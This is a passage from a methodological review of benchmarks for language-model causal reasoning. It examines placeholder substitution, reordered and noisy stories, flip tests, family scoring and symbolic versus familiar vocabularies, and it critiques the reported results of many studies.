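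Yu and Zhou also count results across benchmarks and find a positive gap in 39 of 40 combinations of a model and a benchmark. They calculate that if each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, a result this lopsided would occur about four times in a hundred billion. That calculation assumes the 40 results are independent, but the models answered the same rewritten questions, and three of the models are versions of DeepSeek-V3. If replacing the nouns made some e-CARE items impossible to answer, every competent model would lose accuracy, and nine positive gaps would be little more evidence than one.

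### Replacing names without breaking the sentence

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used cleaner wording to test more than 20 models. Their stories are about the economy, the weather or society, and in each one two independent causes can produce the same effect. In the abstract version, random strings replace the variable names, as in "High u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8". The sentence is still grammatical, and the prompt states the causal links.

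The model estimates 11 probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how likely one cause is when the effect and the other cause are present. The stories contain no figures, so no estimate is uniquely correct. Dettki and colleagues instead check whether a model's 11 answers fit together, by fitting them to the formula

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here b is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the causes, and C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not. With b = 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, the effect has a probability of 82% when one cause is present and 96% when both are. They also check whether learning that one cause is present lowers the estimate for the other when the effect is known to have occurred, as it should, and leaves it unchanged when nothing is known about the effect.

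Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) gave nearly the same pattern of answers with names and with random strings, whether or not it wrote out steps. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, changed considerably with the names when it answered directly, but much less when it wrote out steps. Dettki and colleagues found that smaller and older models were generally more sensitive to the names. These results don't show how accurate the models are, because a model can be consistently wrong, but they suggest that sensitivity to names depends on the model and on whether it is allowed to reason before answering.

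### Whether the information is lost or misread

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) compares two explanations for why a model would do worse on a placeholder question that still contains everything the answer requires. The first is that the model's internal representation of the placeholder version lacks content that the answer depends on. The second, which Yu calls *representational misalignment*, is that the content is there but the model fails to turn it into the same answer.

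To investigate, Yu trained small sets of added weights on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in both wordings. Training minimised the sum

L = L_task(original) + L_task(placeholders) + L_consistency

The first two terms are small when the model gives the correct answer to each version. The consistency term is small when the model assigns the same probabilities to "yes" and "no" for both versions. The table shows accuracy on 200 new questions from all three rungs, which the models answered without writing out steps. All the models date from 2024.

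| Model | Names, before | Placeholders, before | Names, after | Placeholders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 54.5% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 58.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5% | 58.5% | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral-7B, standard training | 61.0% | 56.5% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
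| Mistral-7B, gentler training | 61.0% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% |

The method failed on Phi-3-mini, where the gap closed because the model got worse on the original wording. Mistral-7B did very well on CLadder after standard training, but its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Gentler training avoided most of that loss, but the model learned little from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also failed, but size alone doesn't explain these failures, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded and is smaller than Phi-3-mini.

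Most of these models had hardly any gap to explain. Yu measured four of them on 1,000 CLadder questions before training and found gaps of 1.0 to 2.2 points, with every 95% interval including zero. These questions mix all three rungs, and Caliper's average gap across the rungs was also only about 3 points.

Yu's measurements before training also show how much the results depend on the scoring method. In the Caliper study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% on CRASS with either wording, which Yu and Zhou attribute to a limitation of some models of its size. In *Vernier*, which scores answers by comparing the probabilities of the option labels, the same model reached 84.5% on the original wording. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap between wordings on 1,000 e-CARE items was 13.8 points in the Caliper study and 23.2 in *Vernier*.

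Training may raise accuracy without teaching models much about causal structure. Clarke and colleagues raised four open models above 80% on CLadder with 2,000 training examples and attribute the improvement to patterns in the generator's output. Caliper keeps the numbers and sentence templates, so a model that had learned such patterns would do equally well on the original and placeholder wordings. Consistent with this, Yu found that training Qwen2.5-7B on the original wording alone raised its placeholder accuracy from 54.5% to 75.5%, although the gap between the two wordings was still 9.5 points. Adding the placeholder versions to the training data cut the gap to 1.0 point, even without the consistency term.

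Some of what the models learned was also specific to the notation. After training on X1 and X2, Qwen2.5-14B's gap with the placeholders VAR_A and VAR_B rose from 8.5 to 14.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B had no gap with either notation.

Yu's main evidence for misalignment comes from the models' internal activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a piece of information from these activations. Yu trained one to identify which of 12 groups of variable names a question had used, then applied it to the placeholder versions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy was 48.0% before the paired training and 69.5% afterwards. The training therefore did not close the gap by making the model discard the story.

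The placeholder text still contains clues to the story. In Yu's worked example, "husband" and "alarm" become X2 and X3, but the phrases "ringing X3" and "silent X3" remain, and a probe could detect those. Identifying that a question is about an alarm is also different from identifying its causal structure. Clarke and colleagues found that the story alone is often enough to predict the answer to a CLadder question. A model that had learned this shortcut would also represent the story more clearly.

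Unlike a probe, *activation patching* involves changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's answers. Yu took the activations at the end of the original prompt, about 80% of the way through the network, and copied them into the same place in the placeholder run. On Qwen2.5-7B before training, this raised placeholder accuracy from 53.5% to 60.5%, and the answers matched those to the original wording 97% of the time. When the activations came from a randomly chosen question, the answers matched only 68.5% of the time.

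This shows that the copied activations control the answer, but they may contain little besides the answer. When Yu copied them from a different question to which the model gave the same answer, the match was 96.5% and accuracy was 62.0%, nearly the same as with the right question. Because the patch copies activations from the original wording, it would restore the original answer whether the placeholder version had lost the information or the model had misread it.

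Yu also looked for a single correction that would convert placeholder activations into the original kind. On Qwen2.5-7B, a linear correction fitted on 500 questions widened the gap from 8.0 to 13.5 points, and the best of many variants only reduced it to 5.0. Yu infers that the mismatch differs from question to question. But a fixed correction would also fail if the information were missing, so this result doesn't favour misalignment over erasure. Yu concludes only that the evidence counts against simple erasure, and that changes in how the trained model sets its threshold between answers could still explain part of the effect.

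Training on CLadder alone helped more on CRASS than on e-CARE. Qwen2.5-14B's gap fell from 27.4 to 16.8 points on CRASS, but only from 23.2 to 22.4 on e-CARE. Yu then trained on all three benchmarks together, which reduced the CRASS gap to 5.5 points for both the 7B and the 14B model. CRASS has only 274 items, so the training and test questions must have been very similar. On e-CARE, gaps of 16.5 and 14.0 points remained even though the training included e-CARE. This would be expected if many of its items, like the one about Tom and space, can't be answered without their nouns.

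## Rewording, reordering and adding noise, and changing the structure under the same words

An *invariance test* changes how a question is presented without changing the correct answer. Testers can replace names with placeholders, reword the sentences, tell the events in another order or add irrelevant facts. A *flip test* keeps the words nearly the same but changes the causal structure and, with it, the correct answer.

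A model can pass either test on its own by following a fixed rule. The four stories below all come with the same question: would Ana be late less often if the bus always ran on time?

| Story | Correct | Habit 1: always "yes" | Habit 2: "yes" if "bus makes Ana late" appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain slows the bus, and a slow bus makes Ana late. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana is late because the bus is slow, and the bus is slow because of rain. | Yes | Yes | No |
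| Rain slows the bus, and rain makes Ana late. | No | Yes | No |
| Ana is late because of rain, and rain also slows the bus. | No | Yes | No |

A model that always says yes gives the same answer however the question is worded, so it looks perfectly robust. A model that looks for the phrase "bus makes Ana late" can distinguish the first story from the third and so pass a flip test, but rewording the first story makes it fail.

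### Correlations under new wording

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early invariance test and introduced the Corr2Cause data set. Each item states which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The model must decide whether the claim follows.

Suppose three variables, A, B and C, have no hidden causes, and the claim is that A directly causes C. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, the claim follows. If C caused A, then A and B would correlate too, and the same is true if C caused B, so A and B must both cause C. If instead all three correlate, but A and B are independent once we know C, the claim doesn't follow. A might cause C, which causes B, but C might instead cause both A and B.

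To produce such items, a program lists the possible causal graphs with two to six variables, works out the correlations and independences each one implies, and groups the graphs that imply the same set. A claim is valid only if it is true of every graph in the group.

About 15% of the test claims are valid, so a model that rejected everything would be right about 85% of the time. Jin, Liu and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the valid claims and accepts few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored about 29 out of 100, not far above the roughly 20 expected from coin flips. RoBERTa-Large, an encoder model that they fine-tuned on the task, scored about 95. Its score fell to about 55 when they reworded the claims, and to about 68 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

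The fine-tuned model had been trained on about 200,000 examples built from the same few templates, so its training did not reward a method that would also work with other wording. The result is weak evidence about current models. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, found that OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's reasoning models did much better on Corr2Cause than earlier models had, without any fine-tuning.

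### Stories told backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, varied the order in which stories present events. They linked 4 to 20 events in a causal chain and had a language model write a story with one sentence per link. Half the stories follow the chain from cause to effect, and the other half run backwards. For example, in one backward story, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a successful wine tasting, and the wine tasting came about because of an art exhibition.

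Their main results are for GPT-4o, from 2024. It answered questions about forward stories very well. It was less accurate on backward stories, and its accuracy on them tended to fall further as the chain grew. Having it write out its steps or giving it solved examples made little difference. The model would produce this pattern if it tended to treat whatever comes first in the text as the cause.

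Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the causal graph of the whole story and had a program read the answers off that graph. On backward stories, this method was roughly 50% more accurate than asking GPT-4o directly, and as accurate as it was on forward stories. The gain disappeared when GPT-4o received both its own graph and the story and answered the questions itself. They conjecture that building a graph forces the model to work through the whole text, and that the model uses the shortcut again when it is given the story again.

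The format of the graph may explain some of the gain. GPT-4o was given its graph back as an ordered list in which each event causes all the later ones. Such a list cannot represent two events as unrelated, which rules out one kind of error when every story is a single chain. In stories with forks and colliders based on real causal relations, extracting the graph did not significantly help. The check on human readers covered only the order of events, which GPT-4o was also good at recovering. Three graduate students recovered the order from over 98% of 150 stories, but they did not answer the yes-or-no questions.

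Yamin and colleagues also tested what happens when a story conflicts with what the model already believes. They took chains of three to nine events from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims found on the web. Without showing the story, they asked the model whether one event typically affects another and whether such an effect would be atypical. About 5% of the relations conflicted with the model's beliefs, including one in which streambank erosion leads to higher prices. They then compared accuracy on pairs of events with and without a conflict, using stories told in causal order.

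| Stories | Direct answer | Written steps | Extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Joined from web sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Joined from web sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

The model-written stories are better evidence than the joined stories, which don't always hold together. In one joined story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and the next sentence calls "these accidents" the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence is about accidents in general, so a careful reader might well deny that the chain holds. In the model-written stories, a conflict means that the story contains an effect the model finds implausible, so when it answered directly, the model denied about a third of the effects that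 these stories stated or implied.

### Six kinds of noise

Xu and Fu (2026), in *NoisyCausal*, generated 10,617 questions from causal graphs with three to seven variables and then disturbed them in six ways. In their running example, 10% of people catch a disease, and 70% of those infected take a medicine. Of the people who take it, 90% recover within three days, compared with 40% of those who don't. The share of people still infected is then

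0.1 × (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 2.5%

The table shows how each kind of noise changes this example, what the right answer to the changed text is, and how GPT-4 (2023) scored on all questions with that noise.

| Noise | Change to the example | Right answer afterwards | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.5% | 62.8% |
| Changed value | 80% recover with the medicine, not 90% | 3.2% | 60.4% |
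| Missing value | The 70% is gone | Anything from 1% to 6% | 59.8% |
| Irrelevant variable | People in sunny areas recover faster | 2.5% | 56.3% |
| Hidden common cause | People with strong immune systems recover faster and take less medicine | 2.5% | 54.0% |
| Causal swap | People who recover are more likely to have taken the medicine | 2.5% | 50.1% |
| Changed question | Will uninfected people who take the medicine definitely recover? | Not a percentage | 48.5% |

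Only three of these are invariance tests, at least in the printed example. Xu and Fu compute every official answer from the undisturbed model. A solver who correctly calculates 3.2% from the changed value would therefore be marked wrong, and no solver can calculate the official 2.5% when the 70% is missing.

Oddly, GPT-4 lost least on exactly these damaged questions. A model that calculated its answers from the stated numbers should do very badly once the numbers no longer match the official answer. Either the changed value seldom mattered, or GPT-4 often wasn't calculating. Its larger losses came from added sentences that a solver could ignore. The sentence in the causal swap is even true in the undisturbed example: among infected people who recover, 84% took the medicine, compared with 70% of all infected people. (Xu and Fu also describe this noise as exchanging the values of two variables,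 which could change the answer in other items.)

Xu and Fu got a cleaner result in a separate experiment with 1,000 undisturbed questions. They added a false belief, such as "Many people believe that taking medicine increases the chance of infection", without changing any numbers or causal links. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 56.7%. The accuracy of their own method, in which a language model first extracts the variables and the causal graph, fell only from 80.7% to 79.5%.

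This method gives the model both the graph and the background text, a combination that did not help GPT-4o on backward stories. A difference between the tasks might explain the different results. Most of NoisyCausal's examples need a calculation, and sorting the numbers by causal link helps with that even if the model still reads the text.

The extraction method still lost accuracy when several kinds of noise were combined, scoring 73.5% with one kind and 58.0% with all six. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from bad reasoning, because the mixture includes missing numbers and altered questions. Some official answers also look doubtful. In one printed failure case, 10% of people are infected according to the text, and the question is "What is the infection rate?" The model's answer of 10% is marked wrong because the official answer is 2.5%.

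### Similar questions with opposite answers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is an early and well-known use of flip tests. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the usual rules in this way for 11 tasks, including programming, chess and logic, and also checked whether the models had understood the new rules. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually beat chance under the new rules but did consistently worse than under the familiar ones. (The paper calls these tasks "counterfactual", but they involve unfamiliar rules and not Pearl's third rung.)

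People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so a drop could mean that the model is reciting or just that it has had less practice. It helps to have two versions that are equally familiar. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, construct pairs of this kind from three events. One set consists of umbrella sales, traffic jams and the monsoon season:

- Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No.)
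- Will the monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes.)

Half the pairs have the reverse answers, so that a model can't learn that one phrasing always means no. In the pair about typing practice, typing speed and "city budget week", for example, the first phrasing gets a yes and the second a no. CausalFlip has separate sets for confounders, chains and colliders. One question from each pair goes into the training data and its partner into the test, so a model that gives similar questions the same answer will get the test question wrong.

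Wang and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024. The first had no extra training. They trained the second only on questions and answers, and the third also on written steps that state the relevant part of the causal structure. They began training the fourth with the written steps too, but gradually stopped grading it on them, starting with the earliest words, hoping this would make the model carry out the steps internally. Each score is from 1,000 questions.

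| Training | Confounders | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written steps | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written steps, gradually ungraded | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

The model seems to have learned very little from answers-only training. Wang and colleagues interpret its poor results as a sign that it relied on similar wording, but a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would score close to 0%. This one scored about the same with answers-only training as without it.

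The large gains from written steps may come from remembering causal structure rather than from new reasoning ability. The test prompt contains only the question, not the causal graph, so the model has to know how the events are related. Training on the umbrella question with written steps teaches the model that umbrella sales don't lead to traffic jams and that the monsoon season connects the two. The test then asks about the same three events, so the model could answer by recalling that structure. Testing on sets of events that never appeared in training would show how much of the gain remains.

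Word associations may also help models. In the reversed confounder pairs, the third event is always causally unrelated to the other two. For example, city budget week has nothing to do with typing. A model could notice the unrelated event and answer both questions correctly without knowing the direction of any arrow.

Wang and colleagues then added an irrelevant passage before the written steps in the training examples. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with ordinary written steps and 9 points with steps that were gradually left ungraded. They conclude that the second method depends less on surface wording. But the test questions didn't contain the passage, so the comparison mainly shows which method copes better with irrelevant text in its training data.

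### Reading the passage or relying on belief

A model that answers from prior belief can do well on both kinds of test if its beliefs match the text. One remedy is to remove questions it could answer without reading the text. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed three models, including GPT-5, pairs of events without the passage they came from, and kept a pair only if all three models found no inherent causal link. The test has 4,145 passages, each with three questions: what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if the past had been different. Every question has five options, so guessing would score 20%. These are the scores without solved examples.

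| | Cause | New action | Different past |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

Since all three questions are about the same passage, the decline can't come from harder topics. Each wrong option belongs to a known type, which helps to locate the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash, true but irrelevant facts made up 46% of the errors on questions about causes but only 16% on questions about a different past. The share of claims without support in the passage rose from 29% to 51%. Li, Huang and colleagues describe this as a shift from distraction to unfaithfulness. However, the number of distraction errors did not fall. The model chose irrelevant facts about 190 times on questions about causes and 230 times on those about a different past, while its choices of unsupported claims rose from about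 120 to 700.

Counterfactual questions do require any reader to assume things the passage doesn't state. In one example, a blocked artery went untreated for four hours while heart tissue died, and the question is whether earlier detection would have limited the damage. The intended answer is yes, although the passage doesn't say that the doctors would have acted on it. People scored 91% on such questions, so they mostly agreed on how much to assume. Ambiguity can therefore explain only a small part of the models' errors.

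Changing a name is another way to keep prior beliefs from affecting the answer. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) started from Chi and colleagues' questions about 2024 news and made three variants of each. One rewords the text, one adds an irrelevant cause or effect, and one replaces an important name, such as George Washington, with an invented word. The study tested 18 models.

| Model (all 2025) | Original | Reworded | Irrelevant addition | Invented name |
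|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 64.7% | 70.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.8% | 69.5% | 68.0% | 74.5% |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 61.3% | 60.5% | 70.1% |

Seventeen of the 18 models did better with the invented name than with the original. Yu and Zhou found the opposite with placeholders, but in some tests their placeholders replaced every noun, while an invented name leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Li and colleagues infer that real names lead models to answer from memory. This is plausible, but they sampled a quarter of the generated items and then discarded some after manual checks, so the scores being compared may not come from the same questions.

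CausalityCheck also includes a flip test, in which the model is given either a correct causal chain or one with an inserted error and must judge whether it is valid. Grok 4 scored 77%, and the other 17 models scored between 43% and 59%. GPT-5's 49% is about what guessing would achieve if half the chains were valid, which is surprising for such a strong model. Language models wrote the chains, and some may not be clearly right or wrong.

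### Credit only for the whole family

All the scores so far count each question separately. Testers can instead group the variants of a question into a *family* and give credit only if every answer is right. A model that always says yes scores 50% on the four stories about Ana's bus when each counts separately, and 0% when they count as a family. A model that guesses at random gets the whole family right on average once in 16 tries.

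*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of scoring to current models. The test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 easy prompts with text or images, grouped into 136 families of four. Only two families are about causal or counterfactual reasoning. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when all four prompts in a family had to be right. This rule requires 16 correct answers per family, because a model must answer each prompt correctly four times (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

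If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The actual average is much higher, which means that the models fail repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the others. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably these models reason from text.

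Family scoring also magnifies faults in the test. If a random 5% of the variants have wrong official answers, a perfect solver would fail about 19% of families of four. Anyone scoring NoisyCausal's questions this way would therefore first have to remove its changed and missing values.

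## Natural-language and symbolic test sets compared at increasing depth

Most of the tests so far vary either the wording of a question or its depth. Varying both can show whether models depend more on familiar words as the chain of reasoning grows. Researchers do this by comparing everyday questions with "symbolic" ones, but they call several kinds of question symbolic, and each kind differs from everyday questions in more than the meaning of the words.

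### Four things "symbolic" can mean

| Kind | "Kind people are helpful" becomes | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | X1 people are X2 | The meaning of the names | An order among the names, broken grammar |
| Nonsense words | Zory people are gwet | The meaning of the names | Little, since the strings still behave like words |
| Random characters | a#d} people are u&^ho | The meaning and any resemblance to words | More tokens, and characters that look like punctuation or code |
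| Formal notation | ∀x: kind(x) → helpful(x) | The ambiguities of ordinary sentences | A notation that the model has to know |

Formal notation replaces a question's grammar but can keep its familiar names, so researchers can combine it with any vocabulary. If accuracy drops on formal questions that use random strings as names, the cause could be the notation, the strings or both.

Placeholder names can reveal information about a causal graph. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labels the graph's variables A, B, C, etc., and its generator allows arrows only from an earlier letter to a later one. A solver who notices this can tell without reading the graph that G doesn't cause C.

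Random strings can make a question harder even when the reasoning it requires stays the same. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried replacing the names of family relations with random letters such as "lnqgv" in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. The models struggled with these strings, so the researchers used r1, r2 and so on instead. Both sets of labels are meaningless, so the difference presumably comes from how easily models can read and copy them.

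### Everyday language, letters and numbers in CaLM

CaLM, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 126,334 questions in three modes. Natural-mode questions use everyday language. Symbolic-mode questions describe graphs with letters, as in "A causes B, B causes D", and have the model identify, for example, which variables to adjust for. Mathematical-mode questions require a probability to four decimal places. Among 28 models from 2020 to 2023, GPT-4 did best in the natural and symbolic modes, scoring over 60% in each. No model averaged more than 30% in the mathematical mode.

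These averages don't isolate the effect of familiar words, because the modes contain different tasks. The natural mode includes COPA's questions about everyday causes, which have no counterpart among the letter graphs. Guesses are often right on yes-or-no questions but almost never on questions that ask for a four-digit probability. The vocabulary also varies within a mode. One mathematical question is about sleep before an exam, and others use nonsense names such as "mktt".

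Chen and colleagues also checked whether the same models did well in each mode. Models' average scores had a correlation of 0.81 between the natural and symbolic modes and 0.72 between the symbolic and mathematical modes. When only the models' rankings were compared, the correlation between the symbolic and mathematical modes fell to 0.39, probably because a few strong models did well in both while most of the others scored near chance in no particular order. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings. The largest Llama 2 model ranked low in the symbolic mode partly because it left many questions on one task blank.

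In the mathematical mode, every model's accuracy fell almost to zero on the most complex questions. Complexity here combines the number of variables and arrows, the kind of names and the amount of causal reasoning, so the decline does not show the effect of depth alone.

### When the names supply the rules

Tang and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They generated ten family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts stating who is male or female and who is whose parent. The prompt also contained rules, such as that the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt. The model then had to judge statements like "Lisa is Bob's aunt", half of which were true. In the symbolic version, symbols such as r1 and r2 replaced words like "mother" and "aunt".

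| GPT-4 (2023) | Relation names | r1, r2, … | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.2% | 68.8% | 10.4 |
| Written steps | 86.2% | 71.1% | 15.1 |
| Solved examples with written steps | 91.1% | 67.6% | 23.5 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that models rely on meaning and struggle to reason with symbols. However, another of their experiments suggests that the version with relation names hardly tested reasoning from the given rules. GPT-4 scored 90.0% with the rules in the prompt and 90.4% without them, since it had already learned what words such as "aunt" mean. In the symbolic version, it had to find and apply the rule for a symbol such as r7, so the task was harder as well as less familiar. The notation also differed, because the researchers used the format that suited each version better, with English for the relation names and logical formulas for the symbols.

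They also shuffled the names, so that "sister" stood for "mother" throughout. They report that models did even worse with these misleading names than with symbols. On deduction, ChatGPT did score lower with the misleading names than with symbols (48.9% against 53.7%), but GPT-4 scored higher (73.4% against 67.6%).

Tang and colleagues then used ProofWriter, a set of puzzles with rules such as "If someone is round then they like the squirrel". Knowledge of the world doesn't help solve these puzzles. The symbolic version kept the verbs and replaced the other content words with symbols, so "Anne is kind" became "e1 is e2". The table shows ChatGPT's results when it answered directly.

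| ChatGPT (2023) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 69.0% | 63.5% | 60.3% | 51.4% |
| Symbols | 69.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 52.8% |

Accuracy fell at the same rate in both versions. ChatGPT did worse on both when it wrote out its steps, and its accuracy was lowest with the original words (30.9% at depth 5, against 38.6% with symbols). It more often replied "Cannot be determined", which was never correct because the researchers had removed every question without a definite answer.

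Together, the two experiments suggest that familiar names help a model mainly when they provide information it can use. SimpleLogic's rules are as arbitrary as ProofWriter's, so swapping SimpleLogic's vocabulary should make little difference at any depth.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Roy and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with puzzles at 12 depths. SimpleLogic's generator searches each puzzle for the shortest proof of the query and, if no proof exists, records which conditions are missing. The table shows the Batman puzzle and a possible version of it written in random characters.

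| | Familiar words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Batman is kind. Batman is generous. | Batman is a#d}. Batman is pqrs. |
| Rules | kind and generous → helpful; helpful → friendly | a#d} and pqrs → u&^ho; u&^ho → m=7k |
| Query | Batman is friendly. | Batman is m=7k. |
| Answer | True, at depth 2 | True, at depth 2 |

Both test sets use special markers for "and", "implies" and the end of a statement. The "natural-language" set therefore puts everyday words into a formal notation, and the two sets differ only in vocabulary. This comparison is better controlled than the one with family relations.

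False puzzles need care, since a model could learn to recognise them by some superficial feature. Roy and colleagues describe three ways of making them:

- They remove a condition from a rule that leads to the query. Read literally, this would make the rule easier to apply, so they presumably remove the fact that satisfies the condition.
- They add chains of rules that lead away from the query.
- They replace a condition with an adjective of similar meaning that is already among the facts.

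Random strings can't be similar in meaning, so the false puzzles in the two sets may differ in difficulty. In the one random-character puzzle that Roy and colleagues print, the query contains a string that appears nowhere else in the puzzle, so a solver can answer "false" without applying any rules.

The training set has 40,000 puzzles in familiar words, 5,000 at each depth from 0 to 7. Each test set has 300 puzzles at each depth from 0 to 11. Fine-tuning therefore includes no puzzles at depths 8 to 11 and no random-character puzzles at any depth. The two test sets were generated separately, so the lexical gap is a difference between averages over different puzzles.

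### The results

| Model | Familiar words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| *Without fine-tuning* | | |
| GPT-5 (2025, reasoning) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025, reasoning) | 92.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025, direct answer) | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (direct answer) | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| *With fine-tuning* | | |
| Flan-T5-Base | 76% | 54% |
| BART-Base | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% | 53% |
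| BERT-Base | 71% | 61% |

GPT-5 made four errors on 3,600 puzzles in familiar words. Its scores in random characters fit three errors on 2,400 puzzles. (Every score by depth for the larger untuned models in random characters is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 puzzles per depth there and not 300.)

Adding five solved examples to the prompt changed accuracy by only about half a point on average. The prompt asked only for the label, so the examples probably showed the answer format but no proofs. An automatic search for a better prompt raised GPT-4.1's score by about two points on problems written in familiar words and not at all on problems written in random characters.

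Roy and colleagues conclude that in-context learning alone "is not an effective mechanism for causal reasoning". This contradicts their own results, in which GPT-5 solved nearly everything from the prompt, without fine-tuning. They treat GPT-5 as an exception and suggest that its size and built-in written steps explain the result. GPT-4.1 was limited to 128 tokens and told to give only the label, so its score reflects how well it answers without written steps.

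### GPT-4.1's opposite habits

GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both vocabularies, as the ProofWriter results would lead us to expect, but it behaved quite differently in each. The table separates puzzles whose answer is "true" from those whose answer is "false". At depth 0 the query repeats one of the facts, so every answer is "true".

| Depth | Familiar: overall | Familiar: "true" puzzles | Familiar: "false" puzzles | Random: overall | Random: "true" puzzles | Random: "false" puzzles |
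|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | – | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 94% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 74% | 58% | 89% | 72% | 68% | 75% |
| 3 | 63% | 36% | 90% | 65% | 63% | 66% |
| 4 | 51% | 23% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 70% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 85% | 64% | 65% | 62% |
| 6 | 60% | 32% | 90% | 59% | 58% | 59% |
| 7 | 53% | 28% | 76% | 56% | 65% | 46% |
| 8 | 56% | 24% | 83% | 52% | 63% | 41% |
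| 9 | 55% | 32% | 78% | 55% | 69% | 41% |
| 10 | 49% | 18% | 76% | 52% | 71% | 33% |
| 11 | 49% | 19% | 76% | 55% | 67% | 43% |

When the puzzles were written in familiar words, GPT-4.1 answered "false" to 53% of them at depth 1 and 78% at depth 11. A solver that looks briefly for a proof and answers "false" when it finds none would behave like this. When the puzzles were written in random characters, its answers shifted toward "true" instead, which it gave for 69% of the puzzles at depth 10. At the greatest depths, its answers had very little relation to the correct ones in either vocabulary. At depth 11 in familiar words, it answered "true" slightly more often when the correct answer was "false" (24%) than when it was "true" (19%).

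### What Claude Opus 4.1's drop measures

Claude Opus 4.1 lost 27 points when the vocabulary changed, but the scores at depth 0 suggest a cause other than dependence on familiar words. At that depth, the solver only has to notice that the query is one of the facts, yet Opus got 44.5% of the puzzles right. GPT-4.1 got all of them right with the same kind of strings and no written steps.

Depth also had little effect on the loss. Opus recognised an average of 44.5% of the "true" puzzles at depths 1 to 11, the same as its score at depth 0. A model that had trouble chaining rules would have done much better at depth 0 than at depth 11.

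The scoring offers a more likely explanation. Roy and colleagues retried failed calls up to five times and then recorded the answer as "false". If a share f of the calls failed, and r₁ and r₀ are the model's accuracies on "true" and "false" puzzles when it does answer, the recorded accuracies would be

"true" puzzles: (1 − f) × r₁

"false" puzzles: f + (1 − f) × r₀

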